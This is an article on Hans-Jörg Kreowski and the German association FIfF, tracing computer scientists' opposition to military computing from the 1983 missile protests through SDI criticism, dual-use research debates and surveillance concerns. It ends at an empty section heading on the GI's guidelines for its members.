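# Hans-Jörg Kreowski, FIfF and the responsibility of computer scientists for military technology

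## Kreowski and the founding of FIfF, 1983 to 1984

Hans-Jörg Kreowski is a retired professor of theoretical computer science at the University of Bremen. *Informationstechnische Grundbildung für alle ist Unfug* (Kreowski, 2021) describes his field as dealing with the foundations and laws of machine data processing, so far as mathematics can capture them. Since 1984 he has also worked in the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF), the German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, which he helped to found and later chaired. He keeps the two roles apart. He wrote that his interventions on other questions of computing have no scientific foundation in the narrow sense, though they do reflect professional knowledge and experience. These interventions include his writing on armaments.

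FIfF is a small association, with about 700 members according to its brochure *Digitalisierung — Frieden — Verantwortung* (2021). Most members work in computing, and its fundraising page, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, describes them as ranging from electronics engineers to professors of theoretical computer science. FIfF publishes a quarterly magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation, holds a weekend conference every autumn and has regional groups open to anyone interested. It works on data protection, surveillance and sustainability, but its fortieth-anniversary memorandum, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden* (2024), calls the tie between computing and armaments a central theme of its work since 1984.

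FIfF members wrote most of the accounts of its beginnings. Streibl (2009) gives a detailed one in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*, but he wrote it for a volume honouring Kreowski's sixtieth birthday, taught at Kreowski's university and had sat on FIfF's board. Outside records confirm much of the setting, but the explanations of why people acted come largely from the founders.

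### West Germany in 1983

On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe while negotiating with the Soviet Union over weapons of this range. West Germany was to receive Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles from the end of 1983, and protest peaked that autumn. Streibl writes that millions of citizens signed petitions, marched, joined blockades and formed human chains.

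Opposition to the missiles reached well beyond the usual protesters. Thirty-three bishops and generals from eight countries issued an appeal against them, according to documents from the civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union (2026). In *Say No*, Albertz, Albrecht-Heide and colleagues (1983), citizens of both German states, told members of parliament that opinion polls showed a great majority against deployment, though this was the campaigners' own reading of the polls. On 22 November, the federal parliament debated rival motions from the governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens (Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 10/36*, 1983). The governing parties won the vote, and the missiles were deployed.

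A second dispute concerned computing more directly. The government had planned a census for 1983, and opponents called for a boycott because they feared what the state could do with the answers once it held them in central databases. The Federal Constitutional Court first suspended the census and then, on 15 December 1983, ruled that it could not go ahead as planned. The judges recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide who obtains and uses their personal data. They grounded this right in the constitution's protection of human dignity, and German arguments about data protection have rested on the right ever since.

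Both disputes were prominent in the press. Streibl counted five 1983 covers of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* on the missiles and the protests, and four on the census and surveillance. *Neue Techniken* (1984), an editorial in the left-wing journal PROKLA, observed that peace had dominated publishing in 1983, but that technology now did in 1984, the year in which George Orwell had set his novel.

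By then other professions had organised against the missiles. Doctors founded the German section of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1982, and teachers and psychologists set up groups in the same year. In June 1983 a forum of judges and prosecutors for peace submitted a petition, and a Bundestag bill proposing a non-binding popular vote drew on it. In early July more than 3,000 natural scientists met in Mainz to protest against nuclear armament. People in groups like these could speak as experts on one part of the danger, and computer scientists could do so on the systems for determining whether an attack was under way.

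### The "programmed" nuclear war

Some of them had first raised the subject inside their own professional society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI). Its annual conference in Kaiserslautern in October 1982 included a session on computing between military and civilian applications. Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned there that the use of artificial intelligence to guide intercontinental missiles was increasing the risk of a nuclear first strike. Ulrike Erb, who later became a founding member of FIfF, recalled the session in FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024). She added that GI tolerated such discussions only reluctantly, and that this finally led to FIfF. "Reluctantly" is probably accurate, since GI did not exclude the subject. Nake's talk at the same conference, *Die Informatiker und die Folgen ihrer Arbeit* (1982), on computer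 scientists and the consequences of their work, takes up eight pages of the proceedings.

In the summer of 1983, peace groups at several universities ran a joint campaign titled *Informatiker warnen vor dem programmierten Atomkrieg* (computer scientists warn of the programmed nuclear war). Several thousand computing professionals signed the declaration. The organisers meant "programmed" literally, because they feared that computers would set off a nuclear strike automatically. One of these groups was the peace initiative formed that year in Bremen's department of mathematics and computing, where Kreowski taught.

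Five professors then took this fear to the Federal Constitutional Court. Klaus Haefner, Jörg Siekmann and Wilhelm Steinmüller were computer scientists, Wolfgang Gebhardt was a physicist, and Wolfgang Däubler was a lawyer. They challenged West Germany's part in preparing, building and running an early-warning and decision system for nuclear war in Europe, the computer network NATO would use to detect an attack and decide how to respond. Hügel, who chaired FIfF when he wrote *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* (2012), reproduces the core of their case there.

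The argument started from missile flight times. NATO's strategy of "flexible response" required the system to allow a nuclear counterstrike while the attacking missiles were still in the air, which left a few minutes. The professors argued that neither machines nor people could tell a real attack from an apparent one in that time. An error could therefore trigger a Western launch, and the Warsaw Pact would answer with a strike that would devastate West Germany. The professors thought such an error very likely and cited known faults in NORAD, the North American warning system. They concluded that the government, by helping to run such a system, violated their right to life under Article 2 of the constitution, and that the permanent threat also violated their dignity and liberty.

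In October 1984 the professors submitted further evidence, some of it stronger than the rest. The US Defense Department had disclosed serious defects in Texas Instruments circuits with military uses. False alarms reached the middle level of threat assessment almost every day. In the affair over the dismissal of General Günter Kießling, the defence minister had failed to recognise false statements in an official report, and they argued that a warning system could mislead an American president in the same way. Ronald Reagan had joked during a microphone test that the bombing of Russia would begin in five minutes, which made them doubt that the psychological barrier to a nuclear attack was high enough.

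The false alarms are the best of this evidence, but they also suggest that somebody further up was catching the errors, since there was an alarm nearly every day and no launch. The professors' stronger point is that shorter flight times leave less time to catch errors. Kreowski made this connection in his editorial for FIfF-Kommunikation (2004). He wrote that the new missiles would require automatic warning and decision systems, and the professors saw that an accidental nuclear war, already likely enough, would become even more likely.

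The judges held the complaint inadmissible, so they never ruled on whether the computers were reliable. They reasoned that a court cannot treat a danger as an infringement of basic rights on the basis of wholly indefinite assumptions about its size and probability. Here the danger depended largely on what a foreign sovereign state would decide in changing political and military circumstances, and courts had no dependable method for predicting that. The Federal Constitutional Court had already set a related limit in *Pershing II and Cruise Missile ... Decision I* (1983), issued one day after the census ruling gave citizens a new right against the state's databases. In that decision, it admitted complaints about the effects of a public act only where a holder of public power might bear responsibility for those effects under the basic rights.

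Hügel concludes from the case that critics should act politically instead of relying on courts, and he presents the founding of FIfF as that step. The order of events fits this only loosely, since the professors were still filing evidence four months after FIfF was founded. Kreowski names a more specific trigger in his editorial in FIfF-Kommunikation. The professors had tried to inform all GI members about their complaint through an insert in the society's journal, *Informatik-Spektrum*, which was the usual channel, but GI's board refused to distribute it. Some computer scientists were furious and considered this censorship. FIfF was one result, and in its 2021 brochure it still describes its aim as a forum for open debate free of censorship.

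This account gives one side, twenty years later, and comes from the man who then chaired FIfF. The GI board may have thought it was staying out of politics when it declined to send all its members a brief for a pending lawsuit. Even if it did, the critics had learned that they could not rely on GI's channels for this subject.

### Bonn, 2 June 1984

About 250 computer professionals met at the University of Bonn on 2 June 1984 and founded the Forum Informatiker für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF). The form *InformatikerInnen*, which names women as well as men, dates from 1988. The date and attendance come from the founding declaration, which FIfF printed in its first newsletter that August. Kreowski's 2004 editorial dates the meeting to the autumn, and the 2021 brochure gives an attendance of about 200. There is no real doubt about the date, though, because the *Frankfurter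 Rundschau*, a national daily, carried a report on 4 June.

Joseph Weizenbaum and Alan Borning attended for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the American association that the founders took as their model. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was already an authority for critics of computing in Germany. Erb recalled that his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* had given her the courage to write her diploma thesis on the social effects of information technology, which most universities did not cover in their computing curriculum.

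FIfF's first chair was Christiane Floyd, a professor of software engineering in Berlin. Looking back in FIfF-Kommunikation, Floyd described an alliance of academics, practitioners and students, many of them active in the peace movement. They worried about the misuse of information technology for armaments that endangered humanity and about its misguided use in civilian life, above all at work. She insisted that their criticism was constructive from the start and never opposed technical innovation as such.

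The founders' first concern in the declaration was the growing entanglement of information technology with armaments and the accompanying "militarisation" of their field. They planned to collect and discuss knowledge about the effects of information technology on society and the environment, concentrating at first on computing, military technology and military strategy. They also wanted to sharpen their colleagues' sense of responsibility and to argue in public for peaceful and socially useful computing. The *Frankfurter Rundschau* highlighted their aim of showing the public how the arms industry benefited from state programmes that promoted information technology.

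Kreowski reported on the meeting in the same newsletter, under the title *Aufbruch zu einer anderen Informatik*, roughly "Setting out towards a different computer science". He thought 2 June might prove a memorable day for the discipline in West Germany. In the passage that Streibl quotes, he wrote that the association should investigate, criticise and publicise the use of computing in armaments and in the preparation and conduct of war, and show alternatives. It should also support regional groups, initiatives and individuals with similar aims, which made sense because many founders already belonged to peace groups in their departments.

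None of the four tasks obliges a member to refuse military work. The tasks reflect an expectation that knowledge and publicity will change what colleagues do, and only "alternatives" goes beyond criticism. Kreowski could be blunter. He wrote that the forum was open to everyone who wanted to help disturb or destroy the unholy connection between computing and the military, combining the two German verbs as *(zer-)stören*.

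The founders argued over whether the word "peace" should appear in the name. Kreowski described the discussion in his article. Streibl, who came to the newsletter some years later, found it striking because nobody seems to have doubted that war and the military had to be a central subject. Klaus-Peter Löhr, another contributor to the first newsletter, explained that "peace" stood for the occasion of the founding and the current focus of the work. He wrote that "social responsibility" made clear that members would not limit their criticism to military applications, and that automation and data protection would challenge them just as much.

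In the summer of 1984, Kreowski too wrote that the forum would look beyond the military, its first concern, and in the longer term address the social responsibility of computer scientists more broadly. He gave particular attention to the use of computers to destroy jobs and to exert state control. The concern about jobs came from the trade-union side of the meeting, where speakers had raised the role of computers at work. State control was plainly the concern of the census year.

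CPSR began with a narrower focus than FIfF. Computer scientists at Stanford University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began to organise in 1981 and incorporated the group in 1983. At first it dealt only with computing in warfare, in particular the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to bring artificial intelligence into military systems. It soon turned to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile defence based partly in space, and later to the workplace and privacy. Both associations built on local groups. Relations between them were not always easy. After members of FIfF's advisory board voiced "disappointment", CPSR's Gary Chapman replied to them in FIfF-Kommunikation (1988). CPSR later attracted members in more than thirty countries and gave rise to independent organisations such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center. It dissolved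 in May 2013, but FIfF, which was modelled on it, still exists thirteen years later.

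## His 1986 case against military computing

At FIfF's annual conference in Berlin in October 1986, Kreowski gave a lecture titled *Informatik und Militär: Zusammen in den Abgrund* (Computing and the military: together into the abyss). The text, six pages in print, begins with the history of the computer and ends with a demand on his colleagues. FIfF's magazine reprinted it as *Informatik und Militär* (2011). The reprint lists the Berlin meeting as the association's third annual conference, but the proceedings, *Umdenken in der Informatik* (edited by Löwe, Schmidt and Wilhelm, 1987), list it as the second.

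Kreowski had written on the subject before. In 1984 he and Reinhard Keil published an article on nuclear weapons and computers, "the liaison of the century", and in 1985 he contributed a paper on new military technology to a peace conference in Bremen. By 1986 he could also write about SDI.

### A test mistaken for an attack

Kreowski began with his epilogue, a scenario set on a day between 1995 and 2005. A German broadcaster interrupts its programme to report that seven American battle stations, placed in space to shoot down intercontinental missiles, have registered a threat from an unidentified attacker. Their computers have already started every countermeasure. Ten minutes later, the president has approved the use of nuclear warheads, and three missiles are flying towards targets around Moscow. The Soviet Union fires back from submarines before the two sides discover the mistake and use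 the hotline to stop the fighting.

Three days later a White House spokeswoman explains that technicians testing the stations' electrical systems had switched off part of the power supply by radio. Because of a design and programming error, the on-board computers registered this as an attack. Washington considered a Soviet attack likely anyway, nobody found the error in time, and the president struck back. The spokeswoman reports 114 dead in the Soviet Union and 317 in the United States, where the Soviet missiles missed their industrial targets by hundreds of miles and exploded in thinly populated desert. A thousand-page study then attributes the events to a long chain of unfortunate circumstances and recommends measures to rule out human error in future.

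This satire raises the same concern as the constitutional complaint, that there is too little time to check an alarm. In Kreowski's story, the computers raise the alarm and start the countermeasures, but the president orders the nuclear strike, so this is not the fully "programmed" war that was feared. The faulty program leads to a nuclear exchange only because the political climate makes an attack believable and ten minutes is too little time to check.

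### Military money and "zivilitärisch" computing

Kreowski held that computing had been bound up with armaments from the start, and that military money and wishes had repeatedly driven computer scientists to their best work. His first example was ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945 to calculate ballistic tables. SAGE followed in the 1950s as the first computer-supported control of an early-warning and air-defence system. He also included software engineering, which took shape as a field in the 1970s, because it was meant to solve the "software crisis" of expensive and unreliable programs in a military context. Hundreds of scientists then spent years defining the programming language Ada as a standard for military and commercial use across NATO.

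He listed three US Defense Department programmes of the 1980s, which together cost billions. The first was to produce faster, radiation-resistant chips, which he thought only military applications needed, above all the automation of nuclear war. The second was to remove the bottleneck in producing military software. The third, the Strategic Computing Initiative, was aimed mainly at future conventional wars. He saw SDI as a continuation of these programmes on a massive scale.

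Nearly all of these examples are American, and Kreowski included no important civilian work for comparison. The list makes it plausible that the military paid for a good deal of computing, but it doesn't establish that the military set the field's direction, and even less that a West German computer scientist in 1986 was working for the military. Kreowski himself conceded that projects done directly for the armed forces made up a rather small share of the field.

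He closed it with a word he coined, *zivilitärisch*, a blend of the German for "civil" and "military". He argued that the rest of computing, though large, was no peaceful alternative, because the military was the richest customer for information technology, the most willing to experiment, and bought anything with even a vague prospect of military use. In his view, this demand was so strong that practically every promising approach ended up serving military purposes, and civilian computing was therefore often just another form of computing for rearmament.

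He described three ways in which this happened:

- **Military projects acquire a universal label.** Promoters praised Ada and packet-switched computer networks as useful for everything. People discussed them widely, used them for civilian tasks and gradually stopped thinking of them as military. The armed forces gained methods that met less resistance and more specialists who knew them.
- **Civilian projects find military imitators or buyers.** The American military copied Japan's work on supercomputers and on a "fifth generation" of computers. If its own version failed or ran late, it could buy the civilian results, and Kreowski doubted that the Japanese or Europeans would refuse to sell. He saw copying in the other direction as well, in the European research programme EUREKA, which he read as a reworking of SDI.
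- **Researchers word their topics harmlessly.** They discussed robotics, pattern recognition, image processing, reliability or concurrency (the behaviour of processes that run at the same time) without mentioning any military connection. Kreowski was nearly certain that the military would be the first to use any breakthrough, since it had the most money and put computers into dangerous situations long before they were mature.

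The last of these comes close to home, since concurrency and reliability are also subjects of theoretical computer science, his own field.

Most of Kreowski's account of how technology moves between military and civilian use holds up well. His claim about who controls the field is harder to test, because movement in either direction can be read as support for it. Civilian use of a military network counts as camouflage for its military purpose, while military use of a civilian computer counts as capture of civilian technology. Figures could settle whether the military really was the strongest buyer, but Kreowski gave none.

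Another FIfF member, Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, remembered the 1980s differently. In the magazine issue that FIfF (2009) devoted to war and computing, he wrote that matters had been clearer when the association began, because the concern then was with isolated applications, mostly in weapons, such as cruise missiles that found their targets by analysing images. In his account, computing only later spread so far through work and private life that useful and destructive applications became hard to separate, with methods that help to save lives in the operating theatre also used to kill on the battlefield. If he is right, the term *zivilitärisch* fits later computing better than the computing of the 1980s.

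### SDI and the ten million lines

When Reagan called on scientists in 1983 to make nuclear weapons ineffective, Kreowski took this as an appeal to computer scientists in particular. SDI needed software to control all the sensors and battle stations automatically, and people were talking of an almost unbelievable 10 million lines of code. In an attack, the programs would have to detect thousands of missile launches, identify and track several times as many warheads, distinguish them from decoys and give the orders to destroy them. Some of the algorithmic problems were unsolved. The whole system would also need a level of reliability that was impossible given what was then known about making software, and no one could test it under the conditions it was meant for, a full-scale nuclear attack.

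Kreowski drew on criticism of SDI by a former adviser, David Parnas, an American expert on software engineering. The organisation running SDI had appointed Parnas to its panel on computing for battle management in a letter dated 5 June 1985. He attended the first meeting and resigned on 28 June, writing that the kind of system under consideration could not reach the stated goals and that most of the money would be wasted. He enclosed eight short papers explaining why software is unreliable, why the usual methods for military software were inadequate, and why he did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) to solve the problem. A German translation appeared in March 1986, and Kreowski cited it in the lecture.

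Kreowski predicted that such warnings would change little. Dozens of research teams would write parts of the SDI software anyway, and hundreds or thousands of computer scientists would find the problem and the money attractive. He called the result "SDInformatik". While on the panel, Parnas had watched "the dollar figures dazzling everyone involved". He admitted that he liked money and technical puzzles himself and found the temptation very hard to resist.

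Parnas agreed with Kreowski only up to this point. He stressed that his conclusions were not political, that he had never objected to defence research and that he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He opposed SDI because it would not work. His expertise therefore supports Kreowski's doubts about SDI, but not a general refusal of military work.

FIfF nevertheless honoured Parnas with its prize in 2001. In his speech at the award, as FIfF reprinted it, Frieder Nake said that Parnas had even contributed to Reagan's quiet retreat from the promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, though a speech in someone's honour is weak evidence for that. In a 2009 comment, Parnas held that the problems he had described were fundamental and would never go away. He granted that the United States would need a missile defence as long as other countries had nuclear missiles, but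 he thought it could not have one. The only way out, he argued, was to accept that nobody has a right to such weapons. This position was closer to Kreowski's, though Parnas still based it on the limits of software.

Kreowski also opposed SDI outside the lecture hall, joining many other prominent FIfF members in a public statement. Hügel, who joined FIfF only in 1993, singles out the statement in *Ein FIfFiger Informatiker*, a tribute for Kreowski's sixtieth birthday, but gives neither its date nor its wording.

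Kreowski then returned to the thousand-page study and asked why warnings about faulty computers so often go unheard. He answered that once people accept a technology, they do not question it when it fails. Cars collide and trains derail, but traffic continues. When a technology is new and politicians could still easily stop it, its advocates claim that it never fails and blame disasters on human error and an unlucky chain of events. His examples were the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor, both from 1986.

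Chernobyl fits his argument, because Soviet officials blamed the operators in 1986 and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers put more weight on the reactor's design only in 1992. Challenger fits it less well, because the presidential commission had already found in June 1986 that a badly designed seal caused the accident. For SDI, however, even an investigation that quickly blamed the machine would have come after a nuclear exchange.

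### Two grounds for one conclusion

Kreowski concluded that computing for war is "nicht verantwortbar", meaning that nobody can responsibly do it. He argued that using computing in military technology makes killing in war easier and also threatens our lives when the technology fails. The first objection applies even to a weapon that works perfectly, while the second is that a failure may start a war nobody wanted.

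The claim about failure assumes that complex software cannot be made reliable enough. That assumption is weaker than it was in 1986, because AI now makes machine-checked proofs about software practical at a larger scale, but such proofs cover only the properties that someone has specified. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make the proofs much cheaper. He explained that language models suit the task because an invented bad proof does no harm, since a small checking program rejects it and makes the model try again.

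Kreowski's scenario shows a failure that proving the software correct might not have prevented. The battle stations mistake a loss of power for an attack. If the designers had specified that a sudden loss of power counts as a threat, a proof would have confirmed that the software met its specification, and the alarm would still have gone off. To prevent this, someone would have had to anticipate the maintenance test. Correct software would also not have changed the ten-minute deadline or the president's expectation of an attack.

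Reliable software would therefore remove part of the danger of accidental war, perhaps a large part. But Kreowski also mentioned, almost in passing, that new information technology shifts the balance of forces, at least for a time, and so makes war more likely. Reliable software would not remove this danger, and a defence that worked might increase it more than one that didn't.

The claim about killing still holds in full and is, if anything, stronger. Kreowski objected that people would go on dying in future wars while computers did the killing, and better computers would kill more efficiently. But computer scientists no longer have special authority on this claim. It depends on the moral premise that helping an army to kill is wrong, and Kreowski did not defend that premise against the obvious reply that states may defend themselves and that more accurate weapons can spare bystanders. Someone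 who accepts that reply and shares all his doubts about software would reach the position Parnas held in 1985, refusing to work on SDI but not rejecting military work in general.

Kreowski's proposal to his colleagues was vaguer than his verdict. He thought that only abolishing the economic and social conditions that make wars possible promised success in the end. Until then, he said, computer scientists should begin to work out the "utopia" of a disarmed *Informatik*, with different topics and results no longer fit for war. He framed its content as questions, which he left open.

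### Which work to refuse

Those open questions expose the argument to a dual-use objection. If practically every promising approach can serve war, as Kreowski's account of *zivilitärisch* computing suggests, the instruction to stop computing for war does not specify what researchers should stop. It covers either nearly everything, including work on reliability that might prevent an accident, or only overt weapons projects, which Kreowski himself considered a small share.

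One possible answer is that he was addressing the profession as a whole. A field can change its priorities, teaching and funding even if nobody can classify individual theorems as peaceful or warlike. This is a fair reading of "we computer scientists", but it gives individual researchers no further guidance.

Another answer is to judge work by its client and purpose. A researcher can't control who uses a published method, but can refuse a contract from an arms company, and a university can adopt a civil clause. People can apply this rule when they know whom they are working for. *Verquickung der mathematischen und informatischen Forschung an zivilen deutschen Hochschulen* (Gruber 2018), a Bremen dissertation on the links between civilian university research and modern warfare, shows, among other things, how often they know this. Kreowski supervised the dissertation and was its first examiner,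 and Gruber thanked FIfF for working with him, so it is not an independent check on Kreowski's views.

Gruber started from the hypothesis that mathematics and computing at civilian German universities are considerably entangled with modern warfare, and that people can recognise this without working on military projects themselves. He also hypothesised that a debate about this entanglement has been relevant since the Second World War. He reviewed the history of that debate, then examined cryptology, game theory, artificial intelligence and the mathematics of engineering. For each area he outlined the military importance and described typical projects, drawing on parliamentary questions, ministry papers and company statements, among other sources. He did not claim that his survey was complete.

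He found military ties in every area, but they took different forms. Cryptologists often kept results secret, while researchers in optimisation spoke more openly. In numerical mathematics, military partners drew in students. In artificial intelligence, much of the work took place at institutes outside the universities, where the defence ministry pursued an explicit dual-use policy. One professor at Karlsruhe held a university chair and also headed a Fraunhofer institute that did military research, and the institute recruited students for theses with military content.

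Gruber reported modest sums for the universities, where research funded by the defence ministry grew from 4 million euros a year in 2000 to 7 million in 2015. Institutes outside the universities received about 56 million in 2015, plus 63 million in basic funding for a group of Fraunhofer institutes. These figures leave out most money from companies with arms divisions, which parliament seldom gets to see.

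Gruber had to correct his first hypothesis. The links exist, but outsiders often can't recognise them, because confidentiality clauses or the label "civil security research" hide them. The Bundeswehr's spy satellites used results from a mathematics centre in Bremen, which became known only through a company's press release. He had met the same problem as a working student in industry, where employers presented tasks as interesting puzzles and said little about their use. A rule about clients works badly when such information is hidden, so he made transparency a precondition for everything else.

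Gruber also stopped short of his supervisor's old thesis. He wrote that calling mathematics or computing "militarised" would go too far, since both still include purely theoretical research and projects with only civilian partners. Kreowski could reply that the military later picks up exactly this kind of theoretical work. Gruber's method can't settle this, because he chose areas that illustrate military links well. His selection can show that links exist and how they work, but not what share of the field they make up.

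Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist and peace researcher, has proposed building limits on use into the technology, a remedy that depends less on knowing the eventual user. In *Zur Verantwortung der Informatik in einer technologisierten Gesellschaft* (2016), he asked whether the licensing and authentication methods companies use to protect their software could also limit the spread of cyberweapons. He suggested using internet addresses to make military computer systems identifiable, while keeping civilians anonymous, so that states could check on each other and would be less likely to blame the wrong country for an attack. In *FIfF-Kommunikation* (2021), he argued more generally that because people made cyberspace and computer scientists write its "laws of nature", computer scientists can design peaceful use into the underlying systems.

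The idea is more practical than a utopia, but its supporters acknowledge a weakness. Christian Reuter, who heads the Darmstadt research group that Reinhold later joined, recommended in an interview in hoch3FORSCHEN's *Informatik für den Frieden* (2020) that developers exclude certain uses or release some modules only in encrypted form. He conceded that software is fairly easy to adapt to other purposes. In his keynote at FIfF's 2022 conference, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation (2023), Reinhold gave the hard case of penetration-testing tools, which security specialists need to find weaknesses in their own systems and an army can use to break into someone else's. He also listed as an open question which measurable properties of software might separate civilian from military use, and allowed that there may be no satisfactory answer.

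Built-in limits therefore look most promising where a state agrees to them, for instance in its own military networks. They would do little to control a published algorithm or to stop a government from removing them. Reinhold considers military cyberdefence necessary and is willing to negotiate arms control with the armed forces, although he thinks outright opposition is needed too. His design rules assume that computing and the military will remain connected, which Kreowski would hardly have accepted in 1986, when he wanted to end that connection.

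## On the board and in the chair, 1987 to 2009

FIfF opened an office in Bonn at the start of 1987. That year Reinhold Franck, a professor at Bremen like Kreowski, became FIfF's chairman, and he held the post until his death in 1990. Kreowski joined the board in 1993, left in 1997, when Ralf Streibl took over his seat, and returned as chairman in 2003. By then FIfF had its office in Bremen, in a peace and culture centre called the Villa Ichon.

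Kreowski became chair in a "critical phase" for the association, Hügel wrote in his birthday tribute. Neither Hügel, who was Kreowski's deputy by 2009, nor Streibl explains why the phase was critical. Hügel notes that Kreowski stayed loyal to FIfF, unlike some people who had been active in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Streibl records that the office moved twice between the end of 1998 and early 2001. Perhaps FIfF was short of volunteers, but that is a guess. In 2009 Kreowski announced that he would not stand again, and Hügel succeeded him. Kreowski was also on the board in 2018.

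### Responsibility as a process

In 1992 Kreowski edited a volume in Franck's memory, *Informatik zwischen Wissenschaft und Gesellschaft* (Computing between science and society). Ute Bernhardt, Helga Genrich and Ingo Ruhmann contributed an essay to it called "Der Prozess Verantwortung", the process of responsibility. In the passage that Streibl quotes, they held that computer scientists need not ask whether they are responsible, only how. Their answer had three parts:

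- Computer scientists reflect on the aims and interests behind their own work.
- They help to develop an adequate theory of *Informatik*, or at least stay open to one.
- They answer for their work to society, in an open debate without taboos.

The second part is the least obvious, but a plausible reason for it is that people's idea of their discipline affects what they count as part of the job. Programmers have a professional reason to ask whom a program affects if they think of computing as reorganising other people's work, but not if they think of it as manipulating symbols.

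This differs from Kreowski's 1986 lecture, in which he judged that nobody can responsibly do computing for war. The three writers instead described a procedure. They expected a "peaceful *Informatik*" to develop only once computer scientists consciously took on professional and social responsibility. But an engineer could follow all three steps sincerely and still conclude that guiding missiles was right. The procedure does rule out work that has to stay secret, because nobody can answer for it in open debate. The confidentiality clauses that Gruber later found in university research would therefore fail the third condition, whatever the purpose of the project.

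### Teaching computing and society

Such a procedure needs people who have learned to think about the effects of computing, and the subject *Informatik und Gesellschaft* (computing and society) was meant to teach this. Kreowski gave much of the credit for the subject to Wolfgang Coy, a computer scientist who taught at Bremen from 1979 to 1996 and then at the Humboldt University in Berlin. Kreowski explained why in a speech for Coy, FIfF's *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018). The speech is a colleague's praise, since the two men had run a joint institute with Frieder Nake from 1989, but it is specific about what Coy did.

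At Bremen, Coy and a few colleagues built up the computing degree. They made *Informatik und Gesellschaft* and project work compulsory, and both were still required in 2018. In Berlin, Coy held a chair for computing in education and society.

In a 2002 article that Kreowski quotes, Coy wrote that students should learn information law, economics, the working life of computer scientists, the intellectual and cultural foundations of the field, and how to assess social and cultural processes. He welcomed lecturers who raised these topics in their technical courses, but thought a separate subject was indispensable because the topics have their own logic.

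Coy also worked on the theory Bernhardt, Genrich and Ruhmann had asked for. In Kreowski's view, Coy gave *Informatik* a foundation in the philosophy of science that complements the mathematical one from theoretical computer science. Coy argued that computing was causing a cultural change as well as another industrial revolution. He called this the replacement of the "Gutenberg galaxy" of print by a "Turing galaxy", after the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

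FIfF reviewed this work in 1994 at *1984 plus 10: Realität und Utopien der Informatik* (realities and utopias of computing), the first of four annual conferences in Bremen that Kreowski helped to organise. The participants concluded that FIfF's work had produced results and that the study of social effects had become part of the discipline, since several universities now taught *Informatik und Gesellschaft* and some had professors for it. FIfF was judging its own success, however, and Coy had arrived at Bremen five years before FIfF existed. Its standing had certainly changed. The GI's board had once refused to distribute the insert about the constitutional complaint, but at the conference Coy brought greetings as spokesman of one of the GI's sections and encouraged FIfF to go on playing its political "watchdog role".

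Kreowski and four colleagues published many of the talks in 1995. In 2008 he edited another collection on the links between computing and society.

### Surveillance and the neglected subject of war

FIfF held its next Bremen conference from 28 to 30 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The title, *2001 – Odyssee im Cyberspace*, played on Stanley Kubrick's film. Many speakers addressed the attacks. At short notice the organisers added a talk by an expert on international law. They also changed the theme of a panel discussion to "Computing and war: the end of feasibilities", with the coming "war against terror" in mind. Radio Bremen broadcast the discussion live, with Kreowski, Coy and David Parnas among the speakers.

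FIfF's members also adopted an appeal for peace and freedom. They feared that governments would use the attacks as a pretext to restrict basic rights, erode data protection and extend surveillance to everyone, and that foreign residents, especially Muslims, would be suspected as a group. Streibl thought events soon proved them entirely right.

When Parnas received his FIfF prize at the same conference, Nake said that people rarely warn against wrong and senseless projects, and even more rarely act on their own warnings. By resigning from the SDI panel, Parnas had gone beyond reflection and debate and refused to take part.

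In 2006 the federal government dedicated its annual "science year" to computing, and FIfF answered with a sceptical conference whose title translates as "hear everything, see everything, do everything … thanks to computing". Kreowski and the mathematician Günter Dueck opened it with a public discussion.

Surveillance occupied him for much of his time in the chair. He spoke at a large demonstration against it in Berlin in October 2008. In his letter to members in the first magazine issue of 2009, which was otherwise largely about war (FIfF, 2009), he complained that the national railway had repeatedly and unlawfully checked the data of hundreds of thousands of its staff. He also attacked a new law that required companies to store everyone's telephone and internet connection data for six months, in case the authorities needed them against crime or terrorism. "For we are all suspects", he added.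 The law fits the prediction of 2001, although it does not show that terrorism was only a pretext.

Kreowski admitted in a letter that the military use of computing was no longer the focus of FIfF's work and that members had to rediscover it. FIfF-Kommunikation (2008) printed the letter after the death of Joseph Weizenbaum, the association's best-known member. FIfF's 2008 conference in Aachen, on war and peace in the digital age, was meant to help members rediscover the subject.

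The letter takes up Weizenbaum's argument that science and technology inherit their values from the society around them, so that in a highly militarised society they are shaped by military values. This helps to explain why Kreowski never thought it enough for individuals to behave well. It also raises a difficulty for him, because computer scientists who absorb such values have less reason to object. He replied that they must still say no to war, and must also say yes to peace. Citing Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay on perpetual peace, he wrote that such a peace should not be rejected because it seemed remote. He left open what this "yes" would mean for somebody choosing a research topic, as he had left open the "utopia" of his 1986 lecture.

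Kreowski's last conference as chairman, *Verantwortung 2.0* (Responsibility 2.0), took place in Bremen from 13 to 15 November 2009. The programme in FIfF-Kommunikation, *25. FIfF-Jahrestagung in Bremen* (2009), lists his main lecture, "… vorher – 25 Jahre Informatik mit FIfF – nachher …" (before, 25 years of computing with FIfF, after), at the end of Saturday. Streibl announced it as a look back and a statement of where FIfF stood, and FIfF (2010) printed the text the following March. The GI took part again, and its working group on computing and ethics contributed a talk on teaching ethics to computing students, according to Gewissensbits' *Verantwortung 2.0* (2009), a notice on the group's website.

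### The GI's guidelines for its members

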